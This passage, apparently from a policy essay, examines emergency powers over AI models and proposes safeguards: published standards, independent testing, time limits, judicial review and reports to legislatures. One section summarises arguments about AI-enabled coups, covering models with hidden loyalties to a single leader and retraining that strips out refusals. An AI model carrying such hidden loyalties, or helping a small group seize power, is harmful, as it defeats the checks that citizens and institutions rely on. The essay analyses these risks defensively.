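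The European Parliament has less influence over individual orders. It does not vote on whether to activate the chip crisis stage. It can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, but that would be a drastic response to one disputed order. More often, its members question commissioners, much as Dutch members of parliament questioned Karremans after he acted against Nexperia.

China's legislature has a stronger formal role, because its Standing Committee must approve a mobilization. However, the Party controls the Standing Committee, and Xi Jinping leads the Party, is president and chairs the Central Military Commission. Companies can sue over some requisitions, but the Administrative Litigation Law bars courts from hearing cases about acts of state in defence and foreign affairs. When the government uses informal guidance, such as the instruction not to buy Nvidia chips, a company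 may have no formal decision to challenge.

Chinese officials face oversight from the Party's discipline inspectors, who can detain them and end their careers. A county official who requisitioned servers and rented them out for personal profit would have good reason to fear an investigation. But the inspectors answer to the Party's leaders, so they offer a company little protection from an order those leaders want.

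### Could a small group use these powers to stay in office?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could remove an old obstacle to seizing power. Leaders have always needed soldiers, police officers and civil servants to carry out their orders, and some refuse. A leader with AI systems that could do these jobs would need fewer people. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns about systems loyal only to one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and a small group having exclusive access to the most powerful models.

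An official's refusal to carry out an order can matter even if someone else then carries it out. In October 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than do it. The next official in line fired the prosecutor, but the resignations caused an uproar that helped turn Congress against Nixon. An AI system trained to obey would have sent the dismissal letter, and there would have been no resignations to alert the public.

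Emergency powers could help such a group get the systems it needed. An order to retrain a model might remove its refusals, an allocation order could reserve computing power for the executive, and a letter like Lutnick's could take a model away from everyone else. For now, a developer's staff could resist or talk to journalists, but that protection will weaken if developers automate most of their own work. No government is publicly known to have attempted this, so the argument depends on predictions about AI rather than on past cases.

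Davidson and his colleagues recommend setting rules against using AI to help with coups, auditing models for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to powerful models so that the institutions can check each other. An "any lawful use" clause is hard to reconcile with the rules against helping with coups if the executive decides what is lawful.

But stripping the state of these powers would leave the decisions to company executives, who are also unelected. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in its model risks losing customers to competitors if it withdraws the model. In June, Sacks accused Anthropic of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety" (quoted by Rozenshtein). Even if he was wrong about that jailbreak, the government would need some way to step in if a less cautious company's model had a worse flaw. Davidson and his colleagues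 also worry about coups by the leaders of AI companies, which a weaker state would find harder to stop.

### Proposed safeguards

On June 10, two days before Lutnick's letter, Dario Amodei published "Policy on the AI Exponential", an essay calling for the government to have more power over his industry. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* explains that he called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party in four areas of risk, including cybersecurity and biological weapons. Under his proposal, the government could "block or deter deployment" of a model that presented unacceptable risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

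Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. That criticism would be fair if every start-up had to pay for the same tests, but a rule limited to the most capable models would spare most start-ups. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to write a framework with "meaningful standards and a defined process" if Washington is going to switch models on and off.

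With **published standards**, developers would know before a release what might get a model blocked, and selective enforcement would be easier to see. According to Anthropic, GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws as Fable 5, so a standard based on that ability would have covered both models or neither. Standards would be hard to keep current, because an alarming ability may become common within months, and officials would have to revise them often. They could still keep the test questions secret.

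**Independent technical findings** might have prevented much of the argument in both Anthropic disputes. An outside laboratory could have corrected the Pentagon memo's mistake about access to deployed models and checked whether the June jailbreak gave attackers anything new. But few people outside the developers can run such tests, and whoever chooses the laboratory could choose one likely to agree with them. Urgent orders can't wait weeks for testing, but a law could let officials act first and require an independent finding within, say, 14 days.

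**Time limits** would make officials justify keeping an order in force. A 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress would end a national emergency after 20 session days unless lawmakers approved it. That would take five weeks if a chamber met four days a week, or longer with a recess. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Article One Act* (2026) would also restrict further declarations if Congress didn't approve the first one. Neither bill would cover export orders like the June letter. A limit for AI orders would have to apply to the order itself, and it should allow renewal because a model may still be dangerous when the deadline passes.

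**Prompt judicial review** would require Congress to narrow section 4821, at least for orders that cut off Americans as well as foreigners. Judges could examine secret evidence in private and rule within a fixed number of days. The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies a direct route to an appeals court, but some may choose not to use it. FedEx waived judicial review of its penalties when it settled with Commerce, and a company that will soon need another licence from the same officials may prefer not to sue them. Letting affected customers sue would partly solve this.

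**Reports to the legislature** are simple to require, but they can easily be ignored, as the neglected six-month reviews show. They are a stronger check when a court can enforce the requirement, as Judge Lin did when she faulted Hegseth's incomplete letters to Congress. Congress could extend section 4821's notice requirement to individual letters and demand to see the order, the evidence and the conditions for lifting the order.

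An automatic time limit is probably the hardest of these for an official to get around, because it ends the order even if the company settles and Congress does nothing. But it would do little if the official could immediately reissue the same order, so renewal should require an independent technical finding, even if the first order did not.
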